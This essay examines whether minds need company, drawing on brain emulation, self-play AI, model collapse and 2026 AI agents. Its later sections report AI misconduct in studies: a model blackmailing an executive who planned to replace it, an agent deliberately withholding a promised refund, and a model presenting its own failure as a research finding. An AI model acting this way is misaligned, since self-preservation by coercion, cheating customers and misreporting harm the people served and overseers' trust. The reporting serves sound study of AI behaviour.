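Copies of a single person would help each other reason less than different people would. A group can solve Wason's card puzzle if just one member sees the answer, but new copies of the same person would tend to succeed or fail together. Hanson also expects copies to do worse at creative work because they think alike. People in Trouche's experiment caught some of their own mistakes when they thought their arguments were someone else's, so copies might still catch some of each other's. Copies would also become less alike as they had different experiences.

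Speed could isolate an emulation even when it had human friends. If it ran 1,000 times as fast as a human brain, each second outside would last nearly 17 minutes for it, and a friend who slept for eight hours would be away for about 11 months. In Future Thinkers' interview *Robin Hanson*, Hanson said that emulations would avoid running much faster than this because they would have trouble interacting even with each other. But an emulation might not get to choose its speed or its company. *Sims and Vulnerability* argues that the vulnerability of emulated minds is more a matter of institutional design than of individual ethics.

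### Bodies, moods and human society

Some sceptics think a copied brain would need much more than company. The historian Michael Bess, in *The Implausibility of Transmigrating Human Consciousness into a Machine Body*, argues that the machine would have to reproduce most of the human body's workings and limits, including hormones, pain and lapses of memory. It would also have to live in a human society with friends, enemies, work and moral codes. Without these, he says, the result might be conscious but would not be recognisably human.

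Bess may be right about that, especially after many years. But his argument is about whether a mind stays recognisably human, and a mind could stop being so and remain competent. He also seems to underestimate how much of a person's social past an adult brain retains, since a castaway is still human after the first day alone.

The philosopher Eric Mandelbaum is less worried about bodies and surroundings. In *Everything and More* (2022), he considers theories that a person's body, or even a phone, can be part of the person's mind. If these theories are true, an emulation needs senses, some way to act and objects to act on. Mandelbaum thinks providing these would be a small problem for anyone who had already copied a brain.

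Mandelbaum's more serious objection is that a brain's wiring diagram leaves out neuromodulators, chemicals such as serotonin and dopamine that change how neurons behave. Researchers mapped a roundworm's wiring in 1986, but these chemicals can affect every neuron and connection in the worm. They also affect human moods and motivation. He argues that an emulation without motivation would do nothing on its own, however intelligent it was.

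An emulation without the neuromodulators that regulate mood might not suffer from loneliness, but it also might not want to solve problems or keep promises. Sandberg and Bostrom agree that modelling neuromodulators is probably crucial, so Mandelbaum's objection applies mainly to emulations that reproduce only the wiring.

Sandberg told Gizmodo that a low-resolution body would probably be enough for an emulation, which could do without a spleen. But he said that fear would feel different without butterflies in the stomach. If Damasio is right that people use such bodily feelings to make decisions, leaving them out could impair an emulation's judgement even if it had good company.

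### How an emulation might escape human needs

Evidence from isolated humans therefore applies much more strongly to emulations than to other software. Other software may turn out to need company, but it has not inherited that need from a human brain. The evidence might not apply even to emulations, for several reasons.

A company that wanted solitary workers could emulate an unusual person and make thousands of copies. Christopher Knight, for example, kept his ability to reason through 27 years alone in the woods. If the company copied someone like him, the effect of isolation on the average person would matter very little.

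An emulation might also avoid some of the harm of isolation if it left out slow physical changes, such as the thinning of myelin in isolated mice. Sandberg and Bostrom suggest that engineers could probably ignore the growth of new neurons if the emulation had to run for only a few days. But they think the gradual remodelling of connections between neurons is probably important for learning, so leaving that out could prevent the emulation from adapting to anything new.

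Finally, an emulation could start again from a saved copy. Hanson imagines workers who copy themselves at the start of a working day, with each copy ending or retiring when its task is done. If an operator restarted the same rested, sociable mind every morning, it would never experience more than a day alone, even if the operator did this for years. It would also forget everything from the day before, including its mistakes.

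## What artificial systems show about intelligence without company

Unlike emulated minds, existing AI systems do not start with a human brain's needs, and they differ widely in what they receive from other minds. A program that learns a game by playing against itself may receive little more than the rules. A language model learns from an enormous amount of human writing, and developers can have many copies of it work as a team. None of these systems grew up among people, so they help show which parts of human company a learner can do without.

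### Learning Go from the rules

In 2017 David Silver and colleagues at the AI company DeepMind described AlphaGo Zero in *Mastering the game of Go without human knowledge*. Earlier versions had started by studying human games, but AlphaGo Zero started with a neural network that chose moves almost at random, and improved by repeatedly playing against itself and training on the results.

1. For any position, the network gives each possible move a probability, p, and estimates who will win with a number, v, between −1 and 1.
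2. Before each move, the program explores about 1,600 continuations, concentrating on moves that the network rates highly or that it has seldom tried. This search produces a better set of probabilities, π.
3. The program plays both sides to the end. The rules then determine the result, z, which is 1 for a win and −1 for a loss.
4. Training adjusts the network to make (z − v)² − Σ π log p smaller, where the sum runs over the possible moves. This brings v closer to the actual result and p closer to what the search recommended. (The full formula also has a small penalty for large weights.)
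5. The improved network makes the next search better, and the loop repeats.

After three days and 4.9 million games of training, AlphaGo Zero won 100 games to 0 against the version that had defeated the champion Lee Sedol. It had rediscovered many standard human openings and found new ones. Silver's team also trained a similar network on human games. That network predicted professionals' moves better but played worse.

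AlphaGo Zero is a counterexample to the idea that great skill must come from a culture, which is what Chollet suggests about intelligence in general. But Go is a very small world with unambiguous rules, and DeepMind's engineers supplied both the rules and the search method. The program also had an opponent exactly as good as itself at every stage, which fits Humphrey's suggestion that a machine could provide the changing problems that exercise an animal's intellect.

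Playing only against oneself can leave weaknesses undiscovered, though. Tony Wang and colleagues (2023) trained an adversarial program to look for weaknesses in KataGo, another superhuman Go program that learned mainly through self-play. The adversary won more than 97% of its games, although it was a poor player by ordinary standards. It led KataGo to misjudge groups of stones that formed a ring, a tactic that human amateurs could learn. Millions of games of self-play had not exposed this weakness because neither side could exploit it.

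### Models that set their own problems

Andrew Zhao and colleagues have since applied self-play to language models. In *Absolute Zero* (2025), a single model both writes programming puzzles and solves them. The model writes a short program and an input, and a computer runs the program to find the output. The model then has to work out the program, the input or the output from the other two. The reward for writing a puzzle is 1 − r, where r is the fraction of attempts in which the model solves it, or zero if it never does. This favors puzzles that are hard but possible. One model's average score on coding and mathematics tests rose by about 10 percentage points, although this stage of its training used no problems written by people.

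The computer that ran the programs provided an independent standard, much as the manometer did for Wittgenstein's diarist. Chengsong Huang and colleagues removed that standard in *R-Zero* (2025). One copy of a model set mathematical questions, another answered each of them several times, and the most common answer counted as correct. The second copy improved at first. But as the questions grew harder over three rounds, the share of these most common answers that were actually correct fell from 79% to 63%. Asking the same model again provides some check, since its mistakes vary from one attempt to the next, but it is a poor substitute for a checker that does not share its errors.

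In 2026 *Dr. Zero*, by Zhenrui Yue and colleagues, extended the approach to models that answer questions with a search engine. Unlike AlphaGo Zero, neither these models nor those in the two earlier experiments were ever culturally isolated, because they all learned partly from what people have written. The earlier models had been trained on a great deal of human text before they set their first problem.

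### Culture without company

Some researchers think this reading explains most of what language models can do. In *Large AI models are cultural and social technologies* (2025), Henry Farrell, Alison Gopnik, Cosma Shalizi and James Evans argue that people should stop thinking of these models as intelligent agents. They compare the models to writing, print, markets and bureaucracies, which let people use information that others have gathered.

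Gopnik had earlier evidence for this from 2023, when she, Eunice Yiu and Eliza Kosoy asked children and language models how to draw a circle without a compass. The choices included a ruler, which people associate with drawing, and a teapot with a round base. Children usually saw that the teapot would work, while most of the models did worse. But models have changed a lot since then, and a system that only passed on what people already knew could not have proved the theorems that AI proved in 2026. Models can be cultural technologies and still do original work, just as Wiles did original work with methods he had learned from other people.

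Bolotta and Dumas made nearly the opposite complaint in 2022. They argued that AI researchers had treated intelligence as something a system develops by itself, and had therefore overlooked social interaction, an essential part of advanced thinking. They called it the "dark matter" of AI, after the unseen matter that makes up most of the matter in the universe. They recommended building agents with bodies that could learn from others in real time, through signals such as gaze and gesture.

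Language models have become very capable without most of the social contact a child gets. Developers usually have people compare a model's answers and then train it to produce the kind those people prefer, but nobody holds its attention, points things out to it or plays with it for years. Bolotta and Dumas were right that AI needed to learn from other minds, but written records turned out to be enough for much of that learning.

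Language models help with a question that Tomasello's island child left open, whether the child would suffer more from lacking culture or from lacking a partner. Access to culture gives a language model most of what it needs to become competent. It may not do the same for a child, who hears perhaps 100 million words by early adolescence, while a large model trains on trillions. Children may be able to learn from so much less language because a responsive partner talks about whatever they are looking at, which makes learning much more efficient. If so, company would be a way to learn from less language rather than a requirement for learning at all.

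### Arguments inside a single model

Reasoning models write out a long chain of working before they answer. In *Reasoning Models Generate Societies of Thought*, Kim, Lai and colleagues (2026) argue that these models reason well partly because their working resembles a conversation. They gave 8,262 problems in logic, mathematics, science and other subjects to two reasoning models, DeepSeek-R1 and QwQ-32B, and to ordinary models, including the one most closely related to each. They then used another AI model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, to count conversational behaviours in the working, such as asking and answering a question or disagreeing with an earlier step.

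DeepSeek-R1's reasoning was 34.5 percentage points more likely than that of a related non-reasoning model to contain a question followed by its answer, and 21.3 points more likely to contain a change of perspective. The differences for QwQ-32B were larger. These figures account for the greater length of reasoning models' output. Such conversational behaviour was also more common on harder problems.

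Gemini also estimated how many distinct voices the working contained and described their personalities. In one chemistry problem it found five, including a sceptic who kept re-examining assumptions. To check this method, Kim and colleagues removed the speakers' names from transcripts of real debates and had Gemini divide the text by speaker. It assigned 82% of the words correctly when there were two speakers and 69% when there were four. But every debate had at least two speakers, so this check does not show whether Gemini would find several voices in the notes of one person thinking aloud.

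To test whether the conversational style improves reasoning, the researchers altered the internal activity of a smaller model derived from DeepSeek-R1. They found a pattern of activity that accompanies expressions of surprise such as "Oh!", mostly in conversations, and strengthened or weakened it while the model worked on 1,024 arithmetic puzzles. In each puzzle the model has to combine given numbers to reach a target, such as making 32 from 25, 30, 3 and 4 with (30 − 25 + 3) × 4.

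| Change to the "surprise" pattern | Puzzles solved |
|---|---|
| Weaker | 23.8% |
| None | 27.1% |
| Stronger | 54.8% |

Strengthening the pattern doubled the model's success. It also made the model check its results against the target about six more times per puzzle, so the benefit may come partly from more checking rather than from conversation. Weakening the pattern made every kind of conversational behaviour less common, yet the model solved only slightly fewer puzzles, which is hard to explain if it depended heavily on its internal conversation.

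Kim and colleagues then trained a small model, Qwen-2.5-3B, on the same kind of puzzle by reinforcement learning. The reward was 0.9 for a correct answer and 0.1 for the correct format, with nothing for conversation. Over 250 training steps, the model went from solving almost no puzzles to about 58%. It also began to question and contradict itself more often. By step 120, its reasoning seemed to contain two characters, who referred to themselves as "we".

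In another experiment, some models were first trained on worked solutions written as dialogue, and others on correct solutions to the same problems written in a single voice. All the models then went through reinforcement learning.

| Model and training step | After dialogues | After monologues |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2.5-3B, step 40 | 38% | 28% |
| Llama-3.2-3B, step 70 | 11% | 5% |
| Llama-3.2-3B, step 150 | 40% | 18% |

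The dialogues helped these models learn faster. But the Qwen version that had studied neither kind of solution eventually caught up with the one that had studied dialogues, though it became more conversational as it did so. The models were small and the puzzles simple, so the size of the advantage may not carry over to the strongest models.

### Whether a simulated debate counts as company

These experiments are good evidence that arguing with oneself is a useful way to reason, as one would expect from Mercier and Sperber's theory. But they are not evidence that a reasoner needs company, because all the voices come from one model with one body of knowledge. If anything, the experiments suggest that a mind can get some of the benefits of debate by itself.

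Qwen probably learned from other minds how people argue, because it had read human text before its training on puzzles, so reinforcement learning may only have strengthened a habit it already had. That would make conversation one source of the method, but another learner might invent it unaided. Researchers could test this by removing dialogue from a model's reading and seeing whether rewards for correct answers still produced an internal debate. Kim and colleagues decline to say whether the model's working is a discussion among simulated people or one mind's imitation of such a discussion.

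Evans and colleagues, two of whom also worked on Kim's experiments, draw the much bolder conclusion that intelligence has always been social, and that AI will advance through societies of people and agents rather than a single enormous mind. In their account, each earlier leap in intelligence created a new kind of group that could think. Their examples include language, which let knowledge build up over generations, and bureaucracy. A Sumerian scribe could keep the grain accounts without understanding what they did for the economy, so the system was in a sense more intelligent than he was.

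Evans and colleagues write that primate intelligence grew with the size of social groups and not with the difficulty of the habitat, but comparisons of primate species have not settled this. Even if the accounting system contained more knowledge than the scribe had, the scribe could presumably still think when he was alone. A single member of a group can be very capable even when the group achieves things that no member could.

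Their practical proposal does not depend on the historical argument. They think correcting models through human ratings resembles a parent correcting a child, and that it cannot work for billions of agents. They would rather build institutions in which agents check each other. A courtroom works because the roles of judge, attorney and jury are well defined, whoever fills them. In the same way, a labour department's AI might audit a company's hiring software for discrimination, and a court's AI might review a government AI's risk assessments. The auditors would have different values from the systems they audit, and people would keep some roles.

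The proposal is sensible, but it works only if the auditor does not make the same mistakes as the system it is checking. Two agents built from the same model may make the same mistakes, even with instructions to value different things. Evans and colleagues do not test how different the auditor must be from the system.

### How much company the 2026 proofs needed

Since May 2026, AI systems have solved several of the most famous open problems in mathematics. These systems differed in how much human guidance they had and whether they worked in teams.

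The first success was one of the most solitary. In May, an OpenAI model disproved a conjecture of Paul Erdős about how many pairs of points on a plane can be exactly one unit apart. OpenAI says the model was general-purpose, had no special system for searching through proof strategies, and was simply being tried on a collection of Erdős's problems. But the model still used other people's ideas. Scientific American's *OpenAI announces AI's biggest math breakthrough yet* quotes the mathematician Wood, who recognised very similar ideas in earlier papers that the model had not credited.

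Other systems had almost no human guidance but worked as teams. In August, Anthropic's model Claude made progress on the Riemann hypothesis, which concerns the points where a certain function equals zero. Claude raised the share of these points proven to lie on the predicted line from 41.6% to 67.2%. TechSpot reports that 60 copies of Claude explored different approaches and checked the work, while people mostly offered encouragement such as "keep going". Anthropic acknowledges that Claude drew on decades of earlier research. The Oxford mathematician James Maynard thought the problem had needed a new idea and that Claude seemed to have supplied one.

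The same month, a team of Claude agents produced a version of the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step. According to Anthropic, this took eleven days. People wrote the one-line statement of the theorem and occasionally commented on priorities, but wrote none of the mathematics. The agents checked one another's statements as they went, which nobody had done for Wiles during most of his time in the attic. However, the agents knew the theorem was true and could follow ideas that he and others had published.

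OpenAI used the largest team to solve the Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns the equations for moving fluids. Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (2026) puts the team at roughly 10,000 agents and the cost at millions of dollars. It is unclear how much human guidance the agents had. Tristan Buckmaster of New York University, who was working on closely related problems with Anthropic mathematician Levent Alpöge, publicly asked whether OpenAI had learned from them which direction to take. If it had, the agents would have started with a good idea of where to look, which is one of the most valuable things a colleague can offer.

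Google's Cogentic, a team of agents based on the model Gemini 4, has worked both with and without a mathematician. 杨 (2026), in *谷歌研究院发布6篇由AI完成的数学论文，包含数论、博弈论、图论*, reports that it produced six papers in November from the problem statements alone, with no mathematician involved. One of them improves a limit, unchanged since 1992, on the time needed to factor large numbers. In December Cogentic proved a case of the Cohen–Lenstra conjecture, a set of predictions in number theory from the 1980s. According to Radar Digital's *DeepMind claims proof of the Cohen-Lenstra conjecture* (2026), the mathematician Carlo Pagano guided this work.

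The most celebrated result also involved close human guidance. In November, Alpöge announced that he and Claude had proved the Riemann hypothesis. *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes a letter in which Alpöge says he had the idea of combining two approaches and steered the work to the right starting point, after which Claude "far outpaced me". Their argument derives from an older one by the mathematician Sergei Stepanov, and Alpöge's timeline begins with a related result that OpenAI had announced six weeks earlier.

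These cases are strong evidence that difficult reasoning doesn't require a human companion or a team of agents. The model that disproved Erdős's conjecture had neither. Teams may still help, but these results don't show how much, because a team of 10,000 agents also does far more computing than one agent. A fair test would give a single agent and a team the same problem and the same total computing.

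All the systems relied on the work of earlier mathematicians. They are much more like Wiles in his attic than Hayy on his island, and no system has yet rebuilt modern mathematics from nothing. So they are strong evidence against a need for company, but they don't show how far a mind could get in cultural isolation.

Mathematics may also be unusually well suited to solitary work, because a computer can find the mistakes that a critic would otherwise have to catch. *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (Williams, 2026) reports that the proof of the Riemann hypothesis was 17 million lines long in Lean, and that independent mathematicians confirmed it with several checking programs within about a day. Williams also raises the possibility that models able to solve the hardest mathematical problems might still struggle to plan a wedding, and no program can check a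 wedding plan the way these programs checked the proof.

Even in mathematics, a checking program cannot do everything that a critical reader does. On 26 October OpenAI released several major results. OpenAI's *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding* calls the manuscripts a form of raw research data and describes asking outside experts to organise groups to understand them. One group examined OpenAI's proof that quantum Yang–Mills theory, which describes one of the forces between particles, is mathematically well defined. In *Proof by OpenAI of the existence of Quantum Yang-Mills Theory*, Douglas, Gross and colleagues (2026) point out that a computer can settle whether a formal proof is valid, but not whether the theorem it proves is the one announced. The theorem that OpenAI first offered was slightly too weak to establish that the theory was really Yang–Mills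 theory. The group had to devise stronger tests, which the proof then passed.

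## Whether artificial agents stay reliable without empathy or correction

A group of experts examined OpenAI's Yang–Mills proof, but AI agents do much of their work with far less scrutiny. An agent that works alone might become unreliable because its mistakes build up uncorrected. It might also keep thinking well but treat people badly because it feels nothing for them. Researchers have tested the first possibility fairly directly, but much of the debate about the second still rests on comparisons with people.

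### Models that learn from their own output

Language models normally learn from text that people wrote. In *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data*, Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues (2024) tested what happens when each model learns from the previous model's text instead. They trained a small model on Wikipedia articles, had it write a continuation of every passage, trained the next model on those continuations, and repeated the process. Given a prompt about medieval church towers, the ninth-generation model produced a list of jackrabbits with tails of different colours.

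The average decline was milder. Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues point out in *Position* (2025) that the later models' perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts real text, levelled off at 12.5% to 50% above the first model's. When Shumailov's team kept a random 10% of the original text in each round, the models got only slightly worse.

Part of this decline happens by chance. Suppose a fact appears in one sentence in 1,000, and a model writes 1,000 sentences to train its successor. The chance that none of them contains the fact is 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 37%. If that happens, a successor trained only on those sentences can't learn the fact, and neither can any later model trained the same way. The Inughuit lost the kayak in a similar way after their epidemic.

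In *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?* (2024), Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues trained a series of small models on children's stories, with each model's stories either replacing the previous ones or being added to them. The models got steadily worse at predicting real stories from the original collection when the old stories were replaced, but stayed as good or improved when they were kept.

A simplified mathematical model shows why. Call the first model's error one unit. If new data replace old data, each generation adds another unit, so the error after n generations is n units. If the data accumulate, generation i adds at most 1/i² units, because the new data are a shrinking share of the total. The error can then never exceed

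1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … = π²/6 ≈ 1.64 units.

Two larger language models, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, wrote the original stories in this experiment. A permanent record to learn from therefore protected the small models, which needed no fresh contact with humans. The models that declined discarded the original stories in each round and kept only their own output, which resembles a severe form of cultural isolation.

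*Strong Model Collapse* (2024) seems to contradict this result. It reports that the problem generally persists when real data is mixed with synthetic data, meaning data that a model produced, unless the synthetic share shrinks towards zero. But one of its main comparisons keeps the total amount of data fixed, so each synthetic example replaces a real one. A model can be worse than one trained only on real data without getting worse indefinitely. Schaeffer and colleagues found eight definitions of model collapse in 28 papers, and they think the catastrophic kinds are easy to avoid, although losing rare information is a real danger.

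Synthetic text can even speed up training. Kang, Ardalani and colleagues (2025) trained more than 1,000 models for *Demystifying Synthetic Data in LLM Pre-training*. With large amounts of data, models trained on one-third web text rephrased by a model and two-thirds ordinary web text reached the same accuracy five to ten times faster than models trained on ordinary web text alone. Training only on model-written textbooks gave worse results. The study covered a single round of training, so it can't show what would happen after many.

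*Reviewing Model Collapse and Countermeasures* (2026) calls collapse inevitable when models train only on synthetic data. AlphaGo Zero is a counterexample. It trained on games against itself, but the rules of Go determined who won each game, so its mistakes could not be counted as successes.

An outside checker can do the same job where there are no such rules. Yi, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Escaping Model Collapse via Synthetic Data Verification*, started with a model that had learned to draw digits from only 500 images. In each of 40 rounds, the model drew new digits, a checker filtered out the bad ones, and the model learned from the rest. By the end, its digits looked about as good as those of a model trained on all 60,000 real images. Without the checker, the model's digits became unrecognisable. But Yi and colleagues also proved, for a simpler kind of model, that repeated checking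 moves the model towards the checker's own estimate of the right answer. A biased checker can therefore improve a model at first and later hold it back.

### Two copies in conversation

Anthropic's May 2025 system card for Claude Opus 4, a report on the model's testing, describes what happened when researchers let two copies of the model talk to each other with almost no instructions. In 200 conversations of 30 turns each, the copies nearly always began to discuss consciousness. They then thanked each other profusely and moved on to spiritual themes. By the end, most conversations were about cosmic unity, and many included Sanskrit, strings of emoji or almost blank messages. The same thing happened within 50 turns in about 13% of tests in which the model had a specific task or role.

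The copies may well have drifted because both had the same slight tendency towards warmth and philosophy, and each reply encouraged the other to go a little further. This resembles group polarisation. Solitude cannot explain the drift, because each copy had company. The copies also had no task and no way to end the conversation. When researchers let them end it, they usually did so after about seven turns, before the spiritual stage. Two people told to keep talking might also run out of sensible things to say. Pairing Claude with a very different model would help show how much of the drift came from talking to a copy.

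### Running a shop

Axel Backlund and Lukas Petersson of the company Andon Labs tested models on a longer task in February 2025. In their simulation, Vending-Bench, a model starts with $500 and runs a vending machine, ordering stock, setting prices and paying a fee of $2 a day. Claude 3.5 Sonnet finished with an average of $2,218 over five runs, compared with $844 for the one person who tried it. But even the best models failed in some runs. In one, Claude treated the business as closed and, when the daily fee was still charged, tried to report this to the FBI as a cybercrime.

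Backlund and Petersson found no clear link between the breakdowns and the moment when a model's memory filled up. Limited memory still seems the obvious explanation, since a model could see only the recent part of its records and had to rely on notes for the rest. But often the model misread its situation. For example, it acted as if an order had arrived when it had not, and then based later decisions on that mistake. A colleague might have corrected it, but checking the stock before acting would have done so too.

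Anthropic and Andon Labs then let a version of Claude, nicknamed Claudius, run a small shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office for about a month. It talked with customers all day, and they made some of its mistakes worse. Employees talked it into discounts and got it to stock metal cubes, which it sold at a loss. At one point it promised to deliver orders in person, wearing a blue blazer and a red tie.

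The shop did much better later in 2025, with newer models, better tools and a second agent as chief executive. Anthropic credited much of the improvement to procedures, such as making Claudius look up prices and delivery times before promising anything. The chief executive helped less, and when the two agents were left alone overnight, they sometimes started exchanging messages about "eternal transcendence", much as the copies in the 2025 conversations had.

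By February 2026, Claude Opus 4.6 could run a harder version of the simulated business for a year and turn $500 into about $8,000 on average. The early breakdowns were therefore not an unavoidable result of working alone for a long time. But Andon Labs noticed a different problem. The model, which had been instructed to do whatever it took to maximise its bank balance, promised a customer a refund and then deliberately withheld it to save money.

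Some of these agents now manage people, so their lapses can lead to someone losing their job. Abdullahi (2026), in *An AI Store Manager Helped Fire a Human Worker*, reports that one recommended dismissing an employee for repeated lateness. The recommendation is not evidence of drift, because human managers do this too.

### Judging one's own work

Most office work has no clear measure of success like a bank balance. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) tested six models on tasks from the work of the research group Epoch AI. No model met Epoch's standard for its employees on any task. In research tasks, the models reused existing ideas, relied on their first attempts, and preferred their own output to better work by people.

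An earlier round had 11 tasks, ranging from designing graphics to drafting short research articles (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). The two best models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65% of the grading criteria on average (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026, *We tried to automate Epoch*). In one task, Astra had to run a pilot experiment on other models. It set their word limit so low that 22% of the runs produced no answer, then presented these failures as an important finding about the models' abilities. A colleague would probably have caught this, but so would a careful researcher working alone, by asking why so many answers were blank.

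Greater ability may not stop an agent from favoring its own work. Tech Times' *When AI Grades AI* (2026) describes a study by Jinming Yang and colleagues of 20 models, in which more capable models judged their own output no more fairly than less capable ones, and sometimes less fairly. Trouche's experiment showed a similar weakness in people. An outside critic is an obvious remedy for both.

A critic can help only if the model can use the criticism. According to *Self-Referential Introspection in Large Language Models*, models that revise their own text usually stop improving after a few rounds, and flawed reflection can strengthen a false belief. They also often fail to correct an error even when someone has shown them exactly where it is, so isolation cannot explain that failure.

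The same models that proved famous theorems in 2026 did much worse at open-ended research. Owen and Bye (2026), in *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, asked agents to invent a training method as good as a recent human one that the agents had not seen. The best attempt achieved 15% of the human method's gain, despite thousands of dollars' worth of experiments. The agents got some feedback by measuring how well each idea worked, but a colleague might also have suggested better ideas.

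### The case for machines that feel

An agent could avoid all these mistakes and still cheat its customers. In 2023, Leonardo Christov-Moore and colleagues, including Antonio Damasio, argued in *Science Robotics* that machines need affective empathy to prevent this.

1. Developers have concentrated on cognitive empathy, training machines to recognise emotions and respond in a suitable way.
2. A person who understands other people's feelings but does not share them can use that understanding to exploit them. A machine with only cognitive empathy would resemble a sociopath.
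3. Humans have bodies that can come to harm, and they understand other people's suffering partly through their own.
4. Engineers should therefore give a machine something like vulnerability, meaning an internal condition that it has to keep within safe limits.
5. The machine should then learn to respond to harm to others as it responds to harm to itself.

A page from USC Dornsife, the college where Damasio works, calls AI agents sociopathic by nature and points out that human sociopaths at least fear what might happen to them. *Cross Fertilizing Empathy from Brain to Machine as a Value Alignment Strategy* (Gonier, Adduci and LoCascio, 2021) likewise calls all machines psychopaths by default.

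The comparison is weaker than it sounds. It is not clear that people with psychopathy generally lack empathy, and a con artist also wants money, but a machine that feels nothing has no greed or spite. However, the lack of selfish feelings is not much protection, because instructions can take the place of greed, as they apparently did when Claude kept the customer's refund.

Gonier and colleagues imagine an AI that calculates a 60% chance of human extinction if the population keeps growing, so it releases a virus that sterilises half of humanity. They think most people would reject this plan by imagining its effect on themselves and those they love, without using abstract principles. But a rule against sterilising people without their consent would also forbid it. They say a moral machine must at least understand how its actions affect people's feelings, which requires only cognitive empathy.

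Artificial vulnerability could also produce the wrong motive. Most students in Batson's experiment who felt little concern for Elaine left when leaving was easy. A machine that registered other people's pain as its own might likewise avoid people in pain, or switch off the signal. It would also have a reason to protect itself even when that harmed others. In *How Much Like Us Do We Want AIs to Be?*, Dietrich, Fields and colleagues (2024) add that building a machine with a human-like psychology would be morally wrong, because it could suffer and would probably fear death.

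### Maternal instincts

In August 2025 Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, proposed giving AI maternal instincts. He reasoned that a mother and her baby are the only example we have of a more intelligent being controlled by a less intelligent one. His proposal mainly concerns empathic concern, since a mother can feed a hungry baby without feeling hungry herself.

According to Briefly's *Empathic Solutions to Artificial Intelligence Problems?*, the philosopher Paul Thagard finds the proposal implausible because he thinks AI lacks the biochemistry behind the emotions that maternal care requires. This is a good reason to doubt that today's language models have a mother's feelings, but a less convincing reason to doubt that a machine could be built to reliably put people's welfare first, since chemistry may be only the way mammals acquired that priority. The objection might not apply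 at all to an emulated mind that included a model of the brain's chemistry.

One article agrees with Thagard but argues that biochemistry is only part of the problem. It says that a mother's care is unconditional, while a machine simulates emotion as a strategy for achieving something else. It also says that real care depends on two beings who feel something for each other. The point about strategy is stronger, because an agent that is kind only to earn approval may stop when approval depends on something else. A mother, by contrast, starts caring for her baby before the baby can return much of that care.

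Even real maternal instincts might not produce fair behaviour. Mothers usually favour their own children, as Batson's participants favoured Sheri, and they make many decisions for them that adults would rather make for themselves.

### What models understand, and what they do

Language models already do well on many tests of cognitive empathy. In 2024 James Strachan and colleagues compared GPT-4 with 1,907 people on several of these tests. GPT-4 did at least as well as people at understanding false beliefs and indirect requests, but worse at noticing tactless remarks. Further questions suggested that it could tell what had probably happened but tended not to give a definite answer. In 2025 Katja Schlegel and colleagues found that six models averaged 81% on five tests of emotional intelligence, compared with 56% for people.

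These models learned about minds without growing up among people, but their training text included an enormous amount of conversation and probably descriptions of the tests. In 2023 Tomer Ullman showed that small changes to a familiar story, such as making a container transparent, could lead an earlier model to the wrong answer. All of these models are now old, and newer ones may do better.

Models can also sound wise about right and wrong. In 2024, Eyal Aharoni asked 299 American adults to compare moral evaluations by GPT-4 and by people without knowing which was which. The participants rated GPT-4's evaluations more highly on almost every measure. This shows that its explanations were persuasive, but a dishonest person's explanations can be persuasive too.

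In 2025 Vanessa Cheung and colleagues tested the consistency of several models by giving them moral dilemmas in different wordings. Most of the models tended to answer "no", so their advice could reverse when the researchers reversed the question. People did not show this bias. An agent whose verdict depends on how a question is worded is not a reliable judge, even if it explains its verdict well.

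Good judgement also does not guarantee good conduct. In June 2025 Anthropic put 16 models from several companies in simulated offices where they had access to email. In one scenario, the emails showed that an executive was about to replace the model and was having an affair. Claude Opus 4 blackmailed him in 96% of trials. Some models wrote in their reasoning that blackmail was unethical and did it anyway. Explicit instructions against such behaviour reduced blackmail but did not eliminate it. The scenario was artificial and left the models few other options, so the results are weak evidence of how often this would happen in a real office.

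### Rules, training and outside checks

Training might help where instructions are not enough. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) had AI agents look for training methods to reduce ten kinds of bad behaviour in a model, including deception and flattery. The best methods significantly reduced all ten and also worked on models up to 4.7 times as large. These methods did better than those of 28 experienced researchers, who had up to eight hours each.

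This is good evidence that training can improve a model's conduct before anyone has settled whether it feels anything. But the agents worked on failures that researchers already knew how to measure. The best remaining argument for empathy is that a caring person may notice a kind of harm that nobody has thought to forbid. A strong wish to do right might have the same effect, as it seems to for the conscientious autistic people Kennett described. Nobody has yet shown whether empathy or this wish would be easier to build into a machine, or which would last longer.

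Outside checks can catch some of what training misses. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* describes a test on computer tasks that the company chose to provoke misbehaviour. Astra caused fewer harmful or unintended results than the other leading models tested, and fewer still with OpenAI's usual safeguards, such as automatic review of its actions.

Dietrich and colleagues want AI systems to be team players that recognise for themselves when they cannot solve a problem alone and know whom to ask. This takes cognitive empathy, because the agent has to understand what people and other machines are good at. The agent must also judge its own work accurately, which the models in Epoch's study often failed to do.

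The agent also needs someone reliable to ask. Evans and colleagues propose institutions in which AI systems check each other, and the office shop was a small trial of the idea. Claudius had a chief executive agent to keep it from giving away money, but both were versions of Claude. The chief executive approved customers' requests for lenient treatment about eight times as often as it refused them.
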